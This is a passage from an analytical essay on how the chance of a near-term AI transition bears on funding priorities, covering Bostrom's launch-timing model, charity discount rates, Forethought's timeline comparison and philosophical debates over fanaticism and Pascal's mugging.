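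Bostrom also lets the planner choose how quickly to develop the system. If it would normally arrive in ten years, with safety work removing 5% of the risk each year until then, a planner facing a 20% or 50% risk should build it immediately if possible, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress during the pause. Ten years of ordinary safety work would reduce a 50% risk to about 30%, whereas the pause reduces it to 26% in 16 months. Nobody has shown that safety research on a finished system would go so much faster. If rivals make the pause impossible, the developer who hurried faces the full 50% risk instead of 30%. Bostrom says that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of each other, which is too short a lead for a 16-month pause unless the others also stopped.

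He prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its advantage, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban might last too long, move the work to military programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power build up, making progress explosive when the ban ends. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but several apply equally to the short, late pause he favours.

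Tests would help in deciding when to launch. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing doesn't help if a company launches after a failed test.

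### What changes if future people count?

For someone who counts future people fully, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, the main drawback of delay is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity before the transition, rather than the 2.5% of people who die each year.

If the rate is Stern's 0.1% a year instead of 2.5%, and a successful launch would remove nearly all later danger, the risk at which it becomes best to launch falls from 18.6% to about 0.9%. If safety work also removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38 years when the starting risk is 50%, and from eight months to 29 years when it is 20%.

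Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form, and a fairly small concern for future generations can remove most of the case for hurrying. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* re-ran its model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, these people would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

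### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making the decision for everyone. Haggstrom accepts that unanimous agreement is too much to ask, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

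Jan Kulveit raised a similar complaint on LessWrong, and Bostrom replied that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks when deciding. Calculating how a launch would affect people's interests doesn't settle who should decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison is meant to make a high risk look reasonable, and we accept high risks in surgery partly because the patient has chosen them.

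The risk worth accepting also depends on how long a person has left to live. At a 3% discount rate, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 76% rather than have no launch at all, while someone with sixty years left should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also considers the view that years after about seventy add little to a life, which would favour waiting, but he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it.

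Others ask who would receive the longer lives. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. If only a tenth of humanity benefited, the limit at a 3% discount rate would still fall from 44% to about 7%. Bostrom discusses fairness in relation to when superintelligence arrives, but sets aside the question of who would benefit. This is a serious omission from a calculation about the interests of everyone alive.

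The 40-year baseline is also uncertain. Several readers said that ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by weaker AI, might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer, though he thinks it has been slow so far. If people could expect 80 more years without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would be 28% instead of 44%. A few readers raised a possibility worse than death, that a small group might use a system it controls to dominate everyone else permanently. The model doesn't include this possibility, because its worst outcome is that everyone dies.

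Another reader compared a 97% chance of killing everyone with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same life expectancy, but the second leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable and had shown only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. His first reply is less convincing because his own table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

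Haggstrom and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, both object that Bostrom's analysis leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. Habryka says that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's entire future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of different ethical theories. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

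Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but says this is very different from not caring whether future generations exist. The commenter's calculation supports him, since giving up a tenth of one's own expected years was enough to lengthen the delay from eight months to 11 years. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls this kind of caveat a "deniability clause" and fears that politicians and AI executives will remember the surgery analogy without the assumptions behind it.

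## If a transition is likely soon, which other present concerns lose priority?

An AI transition in the near future matters most for projects whose benefits arrive late. A bednet does nearly all its good within three years, so a transition in the late 2030s would hardly affect the case for buying one today. A school that raises its pupils' earnings in the 2040s is a riskier investment, because the job market may be very different by then.

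A transition could prevent a project's later benefits by killing everyone. It could also solve the problem the project addresses, for example if AI helped researchers develop a cheap and lasting malaria vaccine. Or it could change the world so much that the project no longer works, as when a charity has trained people for jobs that no longer exist. A funder should estimate these chances separately, because extinction would end the benefits of every project, while a malaria vaccine wouldn't make work on battery hens any less useful.

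A transition could also make a project more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does limited good while few people know how to use them. If AI spreads that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and restrictions matter much more. Mousa describes a similar danger for poor countries. AI could lead rich countries to bring factories home and automate the remote services that poorer countries now export, which would remove a common way out of poverty.

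Present choices may also matter more. If the values that developers give AI systems last a long time, persuading those developers to care about animals could affect many more animals after the transition than before it.

### A small benefit soon or a larger one later

Suppose a funder can buy one unit of benefit in year 1 or three units in year 15, and discounts at 3% a year. If there is no chance of a transition, the later benefit is worth about twice as much as the earlier one (3/1.03¹⁴ = 1.98).

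Now add a yearly hazard *h* of a transition, and let *k* be the share of any later benefit that survives one. The project keeps its full benefit if no transition has happened by year *t*, which has probability S(t), and a share *k* otherwise, so the expected share it keeps is

S(t) + k × (1 − S(t))

If a transition cancels everything, *k* is 0 and the slow project is worth less than the fast one once the hazard exceeds about 4.8% a year. A hazard of 4.8% a year gives an even chance of a transition within 14 years. This threshold lies between two of the AGI forecasts, the expert panel's 1.7% a year and the AI safety leaders' 9.4%. The table shows the slow project's value divided by the fast one's.

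| Yearly hazard | Nothing survives | A quarter survives | Half survives | Benefits double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.7% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 9.4% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 21% | 0.07 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The slow project ranks higher at every hazard as long as at least about 43% of each benefit survives. If half survives, its lead is smallest at a hazard of about 21% a year, where it is still 14%. The last column covers projects that a transition makes more important, and for these a higher hazard favours the slow project.

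The chance that a project's benefit survives the transition can therefore matter more than the transition's date. Suppose a funder accepts the safety leaders' 9.4% and thinks a transition has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 30% chance of solving the problem, and a 20% chance of making the plan useless. The benefit then has a 40% chance of surviving intact, and the slow project comes out 13% ahead. Raising the chance that AI solves the problem to 50% cuts the chance of survival to 20% and puts the slow project 18% behind, even with the same date forecast and extinction risk.

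Treating the surviving share as constant is a simplification. A benefit due one year after the transition would probably keep more of its value than one due twenty years after, because new technology takes time to reach people.

### Cook's spending model

Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, applies the same idea to global health and animal welfare funders who must spread their money over many years. Each year the funder divides its spending between fast projects, such as pain relief, which do all their good at once, and slow projects, such as education or animal welfare laws, which build up a stock of benefits that gradually fades. Unspent money earns interest, and each extra dollar spent in a year does less good than the one before.

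The model assumes that slow projects produce nothing more once AGI arrives, because everyone will be either very rich or dead. It calculates how much to spend each year on each type of project to do the most good in expectation.

In Cook's first example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. The example assumes that money grows at 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The second example moves those dates up to 2030 and 2040, so the funder should spend more on fast projects.

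A simpler calculation shows how strong this effect is. If the slow project does one unit of good in its first year, the fast one does five. The slow project must then do 20 in total, which implies its effects fade by 5% a year. Discounting at 3% reduces the 20 to about 13. Adding a constant hazard of 3.8% a year, which matches an even chance of a transition between 2022 and 2040, reduces it to 8.9. A hazard of 8.3%, for an even chance by 2030, reduces it to 6.5. These totals are all still above five, so the fast project should get the first dollar only if the hazard is above about 13% a year. At lower hazards, fast projects get money only after the best slow ones have received some, though this happens sooner if the transition is earlier.

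Cook also assumes a 50% chance that the funder gets a year's warning before AGI, in which case it would spend all its remaining money on fast projects during that year. A charity can't expand pain relief tenfold in a few months without preparation, so Cook suggests that funders consider building the capacity in advance. Cook warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs and intends it as an illustration, not a guide to decisions. The model also assumes that good opportunities never run out.

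Coefficient Giving makes a related argument for spending its global health money sooner. A safe transition could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid, so a dollar probably does more good now than later. This was a secondary reason for its $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. The main reason was that it expects much more money for global health in future, from its main backer and others. A funder who expects an early transition may therefore spend more on malaria this year, even while moving money towards AI in the longer run.

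### Is GiveWell's discount rate too low?

GiveWell's 4% discount rate includes 1.4 percentage points for upheavals such as catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argues that this allowance is too small to cover even AI. A well-known forecast at the time gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, equivalent to a constant 3.8% chance each year. A survey of 738 experts had a median date of 2059, equivalent to 1.9% each year. After adding something for other upheavals, OscarD suggests an overall discount rate of about 7% using the forecast and 5% using the survey.

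Changing the discount rate matters most for deworming, which gives children cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. Much of the expected benefit is higher earnings in adulthood. According to OscarD, a 5% rate lowers the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 19%, and a 7% rate lowers it by about 45%. One would expect falls of that size if the extra earnings arrive about twenty years after the pills. In a review for the charity research group SoGive, Joshi recommends a 4.8% rate, which lowers cost-effectiveness by about 15%.

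A 45% fall could decide whether a programme gets funding. GiveWell (2026) supports programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which represents giving cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveWell (2025) estimated that deworming was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as giving cash in most of the Nigerian states it supported. A 45% cut would lower that to between six and eight times, just above the threshold. But deworming has already lost priority for reasons unrelated to AI. After years of treatment, infections with soil-transmitted worms in Kenya had fallen by 82%, and GiveWell decided that the grants took too much staff time for their size.

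OscarD's adjustment probably goes too far because it assumes the benefit ends when AI arrives, which means setting the surviving share in the table above to zero. The commenter MichaelStJules replied that a transition might take years to affect the poorest countries, and OscarD agreed that this weakens the conclusion.

The same forecast may favour projects that save lives. A child saved from malaria today might live long enough to benefit from AI medicine. If the child would otherwise live another 60 years, a 1% chance of living Bostrom's 1,400 years instead would add about 13 years in expectation. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years would subtract about five. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why a funder shouldn't apply the deworming adjustment to bednets.

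*A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned from Rethink Priorities in 2023, recommends a rate of 4.3%, mostly because of a higher forecast for economic growth. It leaves the 1.4 percentage points for upheavals unchanged, with low confidence. By then GiveWell was also discounting health benefits, but only for upheavals.

The review found that the choice of curvature could matter much more. GiveWell measures extra income in percentages and usually assumes a curvature of 1, which means that a 10% raise does a rich person as much good as a poor one. Future growth then gives no reason to discount a percentage gain. But GiveWell uses a curvature of 1.59 to calculate the discount rate. Using 1 in both places would lower the recommended rate from 4.3% to 2.3%. Adding OscarD's three points for AI would then raise it to 5.3%.

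In January 2026, The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published evaluations of the Rethink Priorities report. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) relay the criticism that GiveWell's 4% is equivalent to discounting a fixed sum of money at more than 7%. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a fixed sum is a smaller percentage of income each year, so the two rates combine to about 7% (1.04 × 1.03 ≈ 1.07). By the same arithmetic, OscarD's 7% would be about 10%. GiveWell's rate needs this conversion before it is compared with the rates that governments use.

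GiveWell's latest published discount rate is still 4%. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) treats that figure as current and recommends 4.3%, despite "enormous uncertainty". *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) argues that there is little point in choosing between 4% and 4.3% when the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least that much. That seems right, but a transition soon could change the rate by several percentage points, and would affect some programmes far more than others.

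### Would AI solve the other problems anyway?

Some people think a near transition makes almost all other work pointless. They argue that if AI goes well, it will end disease, poverty and factory farming without our help, and if it goes badly, we will all be dead.

The risk that AI kills everyone removes only part of the value of other work. If that risk is 10%, a project that depends on people being alive afterwards keeps 90% of its expected value. Nuclear war could also make most other work irrelevant, and few people take that as a reason to stop treating the sick. Some bad outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would leave people alive. Work that strengthens democratic institutions becomes more valuable if AI makes a permanent dictatorship more likely.

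Whether AI would solve a problem depends on what is holding up progress. AI is already good at scientific discovery, and it will probably make many things cheaper. That could be enough for malaria, since no industry profits from the disease or lobbies to protect it. HIV shows the limits of discovery. Effective drugs already exist, but many patients depend on foreign aid to get them, and a government can cut that aid.

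Factory farming is an even harder case. AI might design cheap cultured meat, grown from animal cells, but people have been slow to accept meat substitutes. Meat producers can also use AI to lower their costs and lobby against new rules. An AI that does what most people now want might simply make factory farms more efficient, and they could then hold many more animals.

If cultured meat became far cheaper than ordinary meat, investors could build many plants at once, and tastes might change quickly. Richer consumers could also afford better treatment of animals. I think building factories is unlikely to delay the switch to cultured meat for long, but I'm much less sure that people would want the product. AI is therefore more likely to overtake research into production methods than campaigns to change the law or public attitudes.

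Another argument is that charities should save their money until the transition is over, because nobody can plan for such an unpredictable world. That makes sense for a detailed study of clinics in a country whose health system AI may soon replace, but less so for research into what causes chickens to suffer, which will probably remain useful. Waiting also causes experienced staff to leave and organisations to close. If unpredictability were a good enough reason to stop, it would also count against much AI safety work, because a method that works on today's models may fail on their successors.

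Confident predictions about new technology have also failed. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century unless something unforeseeable happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. One failed forecast is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to treat a complete break with the past as certain.

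### Undercut or outweighed?

A project can lose its funding to a better one without becoming any less valuable. Many people who favour AI work accept that a transition might leave bednets as useful as ever, but argue that reducing the danger from AI does much more good.

This argument depends mainly on how much AI safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Counting only people alive today, $10 billion of AI safety work does as much good as the same spending on bednets if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.05 percentage points. AI work is ten times better if the reduction is 0.5 points, even if a transition would not reduce the value of bednets, but bednets are ten times better if the reduction is only 0.005 points, even if a transition is certain to come soon.

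A slow project can lose priority both because AI work is valuable and because a transition could reduce the project's own value. Suppose an education programme would, if no transition occurred, do three times as much good per dollar as the best available AI project. If the chance of a transition reduces the programme's value by half, it still does 1.5 times as much good as the AI project. If the reduction is 80%, it does only 60% as much. The same reduction cannot apply to every cause, because a transition could make nuclear security or the control of dangerous pathogens more important.

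### Is effort worth more if the transition comes early?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether preparing for an early transition does more good than preparing for a later one. People who expect an early transition often say it does, because fewer people would be ready and the danger would be greater. The paper compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

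Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, separates two ways of doing good:

Preventing AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Improving the future = increase in the value of the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

An early transition might allow a larger reduction in takeover risk but lead to a worse future even if there is no takeover because, for instance, society would have less time to prevent a small group from seizing power. A later transition gives institutions time to prepare but also makes it more likely that China leads in AI, which Forethought expects to concentrate power.

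Two of the group's researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if there is no takeover. Each multiplied the probabilities of four things going well.

| What must go well | 2027: Mia / Will | 2035: Mia / Will | 2045: Mia / Will |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
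| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Those values survive debate and bargaining | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

(Forethought gives 14% for Mia's last figure, but her four probabilities multiply to 16%.)

On these numbers, preventing a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. To match a project that lowers takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035, a project aimed at 2027 would have to lower it by about 1.3 points on Mia's estimates, or a little over 1.5 on Will's.

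Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that standard, so they should focus on early dates. Large funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well within a year or two. Forethought says the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on 2045, because a takeover is less likely in that world.

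A funder must also multiply these values by the probability of each date. If 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, then on Mia's figures the project aimed at 2027 would have to lower the risk by about four points to match a project that lowers it by one point in 2035. Evidence of faster progress since Forethought published its note in January 2026 raises the probability of an early date, but spending billions of dollars well in a year is no easier.

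The numbers are weak evidence, because Mia and Will disagree by a factor of three or more about whether people with good values will have power, and Forethought says that it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. Urgency alone also doesn't show where effort achieves most. An early transition date counts against some slow projects in global health, but also against slow projects even within AI safety, such as recruiting school pupils or supporting candidates for junior political office.

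### Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics think existential risk from AI already gets too much attention at the expense of other concerns, including the harm AI does now. In *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says that people should worry about an apocalypse, but that the focus on existential risk is "stealing all the attention". He would rather discuss how employers can use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, how it is damaging schools, and how it could improve teaching and health care. Others say this focus also distracts from biased algorithms, poor working conditions and AI's effect on the environment.

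*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, the researchers showed different groups news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried people were about various dangers. Those who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Across the experiments, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

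*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one concern about AI usually strengthens others. That goes further than the experiments, which support only the claim that reading about one danger doesn't reduce concern about another. Hoes also claimed less in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

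People can also worry about many things at once much more easily than a legislature can debate them. The experiments recorded people's answers soon after they read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of news coverage would do, or how editors and politicians divide their time. Mollick's complaint is partly about public debate, so the experiments don't refute it.

Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, a campaign to prevent extinction might do better by talking about work and family.

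One concern is most likely to displace another in funders' budgets, but whether it does depends on how they divide their money. Coefficient Giving has been expanding its AI work rapidly, yet it raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations more than fivefold in 2026. But if a funder sets aside a fixed sum for all existential risks, every extra dollar for AI has to come from work on nuclear war or pandemics, both of which AI may be making worse.

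## Should small probabilities of enormous outcomes decide our priorities?

Longtermist estimates often multiply a very small probability by a very large number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth a trillion lives in expectation. A funder who maximizes expected lives saved should choose that gamble over saving a billion people for certain, even though the gamble will almost certainly achieve nothing.

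Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good outcome is better than any certain, moderately good one. This follows if value has no upper limit and we should multiply value by probability. For any certain benefit *v* and probability *p*, a prize worth more than *v*/*p* makes the gamble better.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will create infinitely many blissful lives if the universe has the right structure and this donation is decisive. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. A large enough finite number of lives would give the same result.

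Giving something up for an unlikely benefit can be reasonable. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman who misses her mother's birthday party because her cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Most people would call that sensible. This reasoning becomes a problem when value has no limit, because a large enough prize can then make up for any probability, however small.

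### Pascal's Mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a story, using the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for it. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the chance of that is perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100.

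The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

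Pascal may have been wrong to use the same probability for a promise of any size, although he let the probability fall as the promise grew when the offer was money. If it had kept falling in proportion, the mugger would have gained nothing by promising more. But, as with estimates of a very large future, it is hard to be sure that the probability always falls that fast.

Pascal might also consider that another stranger could reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. These are good reasons to distrust a particular mugger, but they don't settle what to do when the probability really is tiny and the prize really is that large.

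### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why fanaticism is hard to reject. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

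| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worth taking because it raises the expected number of years of life almost tenfold. But someone who accepts every trade gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

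Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternative is to stop at some point, however many years the devil adds. Anyone who does so must think that a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any finite gain, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

The only other way to avoid this conclusion is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person who preferred each ticket to the one before, and also preferred the first ticket to the final one, would pay for every trade and end up with the first ticket again and less money.

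The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Unless some small loss of probability outweighs every possible gain, the devil can always offer another attractive trade, and enough of these trades bring the probability as close to zero as he likes.

### What happened in the Indus Valley?

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, since people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

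His main arguments concern events that nobody can change, and Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument about distant galaxies. Suppose a timid person prefers a 10.001% chance of creating a million happy lives to a 10% chance of creating any larger number. Now suppose that, in the 10% case, a million of those lives will exist in another galaxy whatever she does. She is then choosing between a 0.001% chance of adding a million lives and a 10% chance of adding any number, however large, and her timidity still commits her to the 0.001% chance.

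Wilkinson's version uses the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which we know little. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and thinks a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving 1,000 for certain. If she wants to maximise the total value of the world, past and future, that total includes the lives of people in the Indus Valley.

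Saving 1,000 lives for certain brings the total up to a given level only if everything else falls short of that level by less than 1,000 lives, which is extremely unlikely if the donor is uncertain enough about the past. If the prize is large enough, the gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making up even a much greater shortfall. Wilkinson proves that, with the right spread of uncertainty, the gamble is more likely to reach any given level. The gamble is then the better choice by stochastic dominance, a principle that very few decision theorists reject.

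But if archaeologists discovered exactly how good those ancient lives were, the donor would go back to thinking the gamble was no better than the alternative, whatever they had found. She knows this in advance. Wilkinson thinks it would be deeply irrational to prefer the gamble in the meantime, and that accepting fanaticism is less bad than being irrational in this way.

Russell replies that both arguments rely on principles that, in their general form, conflict with fanaticism or with stochastic dominance. The galaxy argument assumes that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. To test this, Russell imagines a lottery, W, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but give one life fewer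 in each case, so W is better than either. If the galaxy argument's assumption is right, W here plus an identical result in another galaxy must be better than X here plus Y there.

An extra coin flip can decide how many lives X and Y create. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep the right odds, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. The two combinations therefore have identical results, and neither can be better.

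The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that one option can't be better than another if it would no longer be better once we learned more, whatever we learned. Fanaticism itself violates this principle because it allows a lottery to be better than any of its possible results. If two such lotteries are independent and one has slightly larger prizes, that one is better. But once we knew its result, whatever it was, we would prefer the other lottery.

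Russell shows that restricted versions of these principles, which cover only finitely many possibilities, do support fanaticism when combined with other plausible assumptions. He finds all the consistent views very strange and doesn't choose between them. Russell's results weaken Wilkinson's case, because Wilkinson can't fault his opponents for breaking a rule that fanaticism also breaks.

Fanaticism has other problems. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any certain finite life, so is the same chance of an infinite life. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost sure infinite value is impossible but still spends nearly all its resources looking for it, instead of building a utopia. For now, protecting civilisation may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value, so fanatics might behave fairly normally. But their reasons would be odd. For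 example, their main reason not to smoke would be to live until someone discovers how to make their lives infinitely good.

Even people who think fanaticism is probably wrong may find it hard to avoid. If they weigh moral theories by probability, as they would any other uncertainty, a fanatical theory they give a 1% chance of being true can still outweigh the others, because a prize 100 times larger offsets the low probability. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty some other way.

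### Can value have an upper limit?

A funder can avoid fanaticism by using a utility function that levels off. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Saving 2,500 people for certain is then worth about 250,000 times as much as a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁴, and that ratio barely changes if the chance is of saving a million times more people.

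The drawback is that the value of helping someone depends on how many other people there are. If 10¹⁶ happy people already lived in distant galaxies, saving the same 2,500 people would add about a trillionth as much utility. It is hard to believe that curing malaria matters less because people in other galaxies are happy.

Long shots can still take priority when there is a limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world's total value is already close to the limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore rank higher.

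*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) raises another problem: if value depends on the sum of everyone's welfare, a bounded theory can recommend gambles that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets ten more years of life. The alternative gives both of them 11 more years on heads and neither any on tails. Each person would prefer the alternative, which offers a 50% chance of 11 years instead of a 50% chance of ten. But a planner whose utility function levels off quickly enough would choose the first option, because a certain total of ten years has more utility than an even chance of 22.

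### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but that each of us lives only once and makes too few choices for the results to average out.

Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so the results of those choices can average out. Averaging works for moderately long odds, but if all eight billion people alive each took a separate one-in-a-trillion gamble, the chance that even one of them would win is less than 1%. Many long shots also fail together. For example, if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computing, every donation to that research is wasted.

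The harder problem for Monton is how to apply the rule. An even chance of ten happy years seems well above any threshold, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. Someone who ignored each possibility separately would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved version that ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores those at either extreme, except to break ties. But on this version, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is still no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

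Kosonen examines how someone could exploit people who ignore small probabilities, and finds one scheme, the Independence Money Pump, especially hard to answer. To see how such a scheme can work, suppose Ann ignores chances below one in a million, and would rather have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a huge prize than a small prize for certain. She holds a raffle ticket with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being drawn. If it is drawn, she gets the 1-in-1,000 chance of the huge prize.

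Her overall chance of the huge prize is one in 10 million, which she ignores, so she pays a penny to exchange that chance for the small prize if her ticket is drawn. If it is drawn, she pays another penny to switch back. Whether or not her ticket is drawn, she ends up with her original gamble and less money. She could refuse the first trade if she foresaw the second, but she would then be keeping a ticket she ranks lower by her own rule.

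### Would a cautious person want humanity to end?

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives bad results more weight than expected value does. The calculation starts with the worst possible result and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by *r*(*p*), a function of the probability *p* of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², for example, an improvement with a 60% chance counts for 36% of its value.

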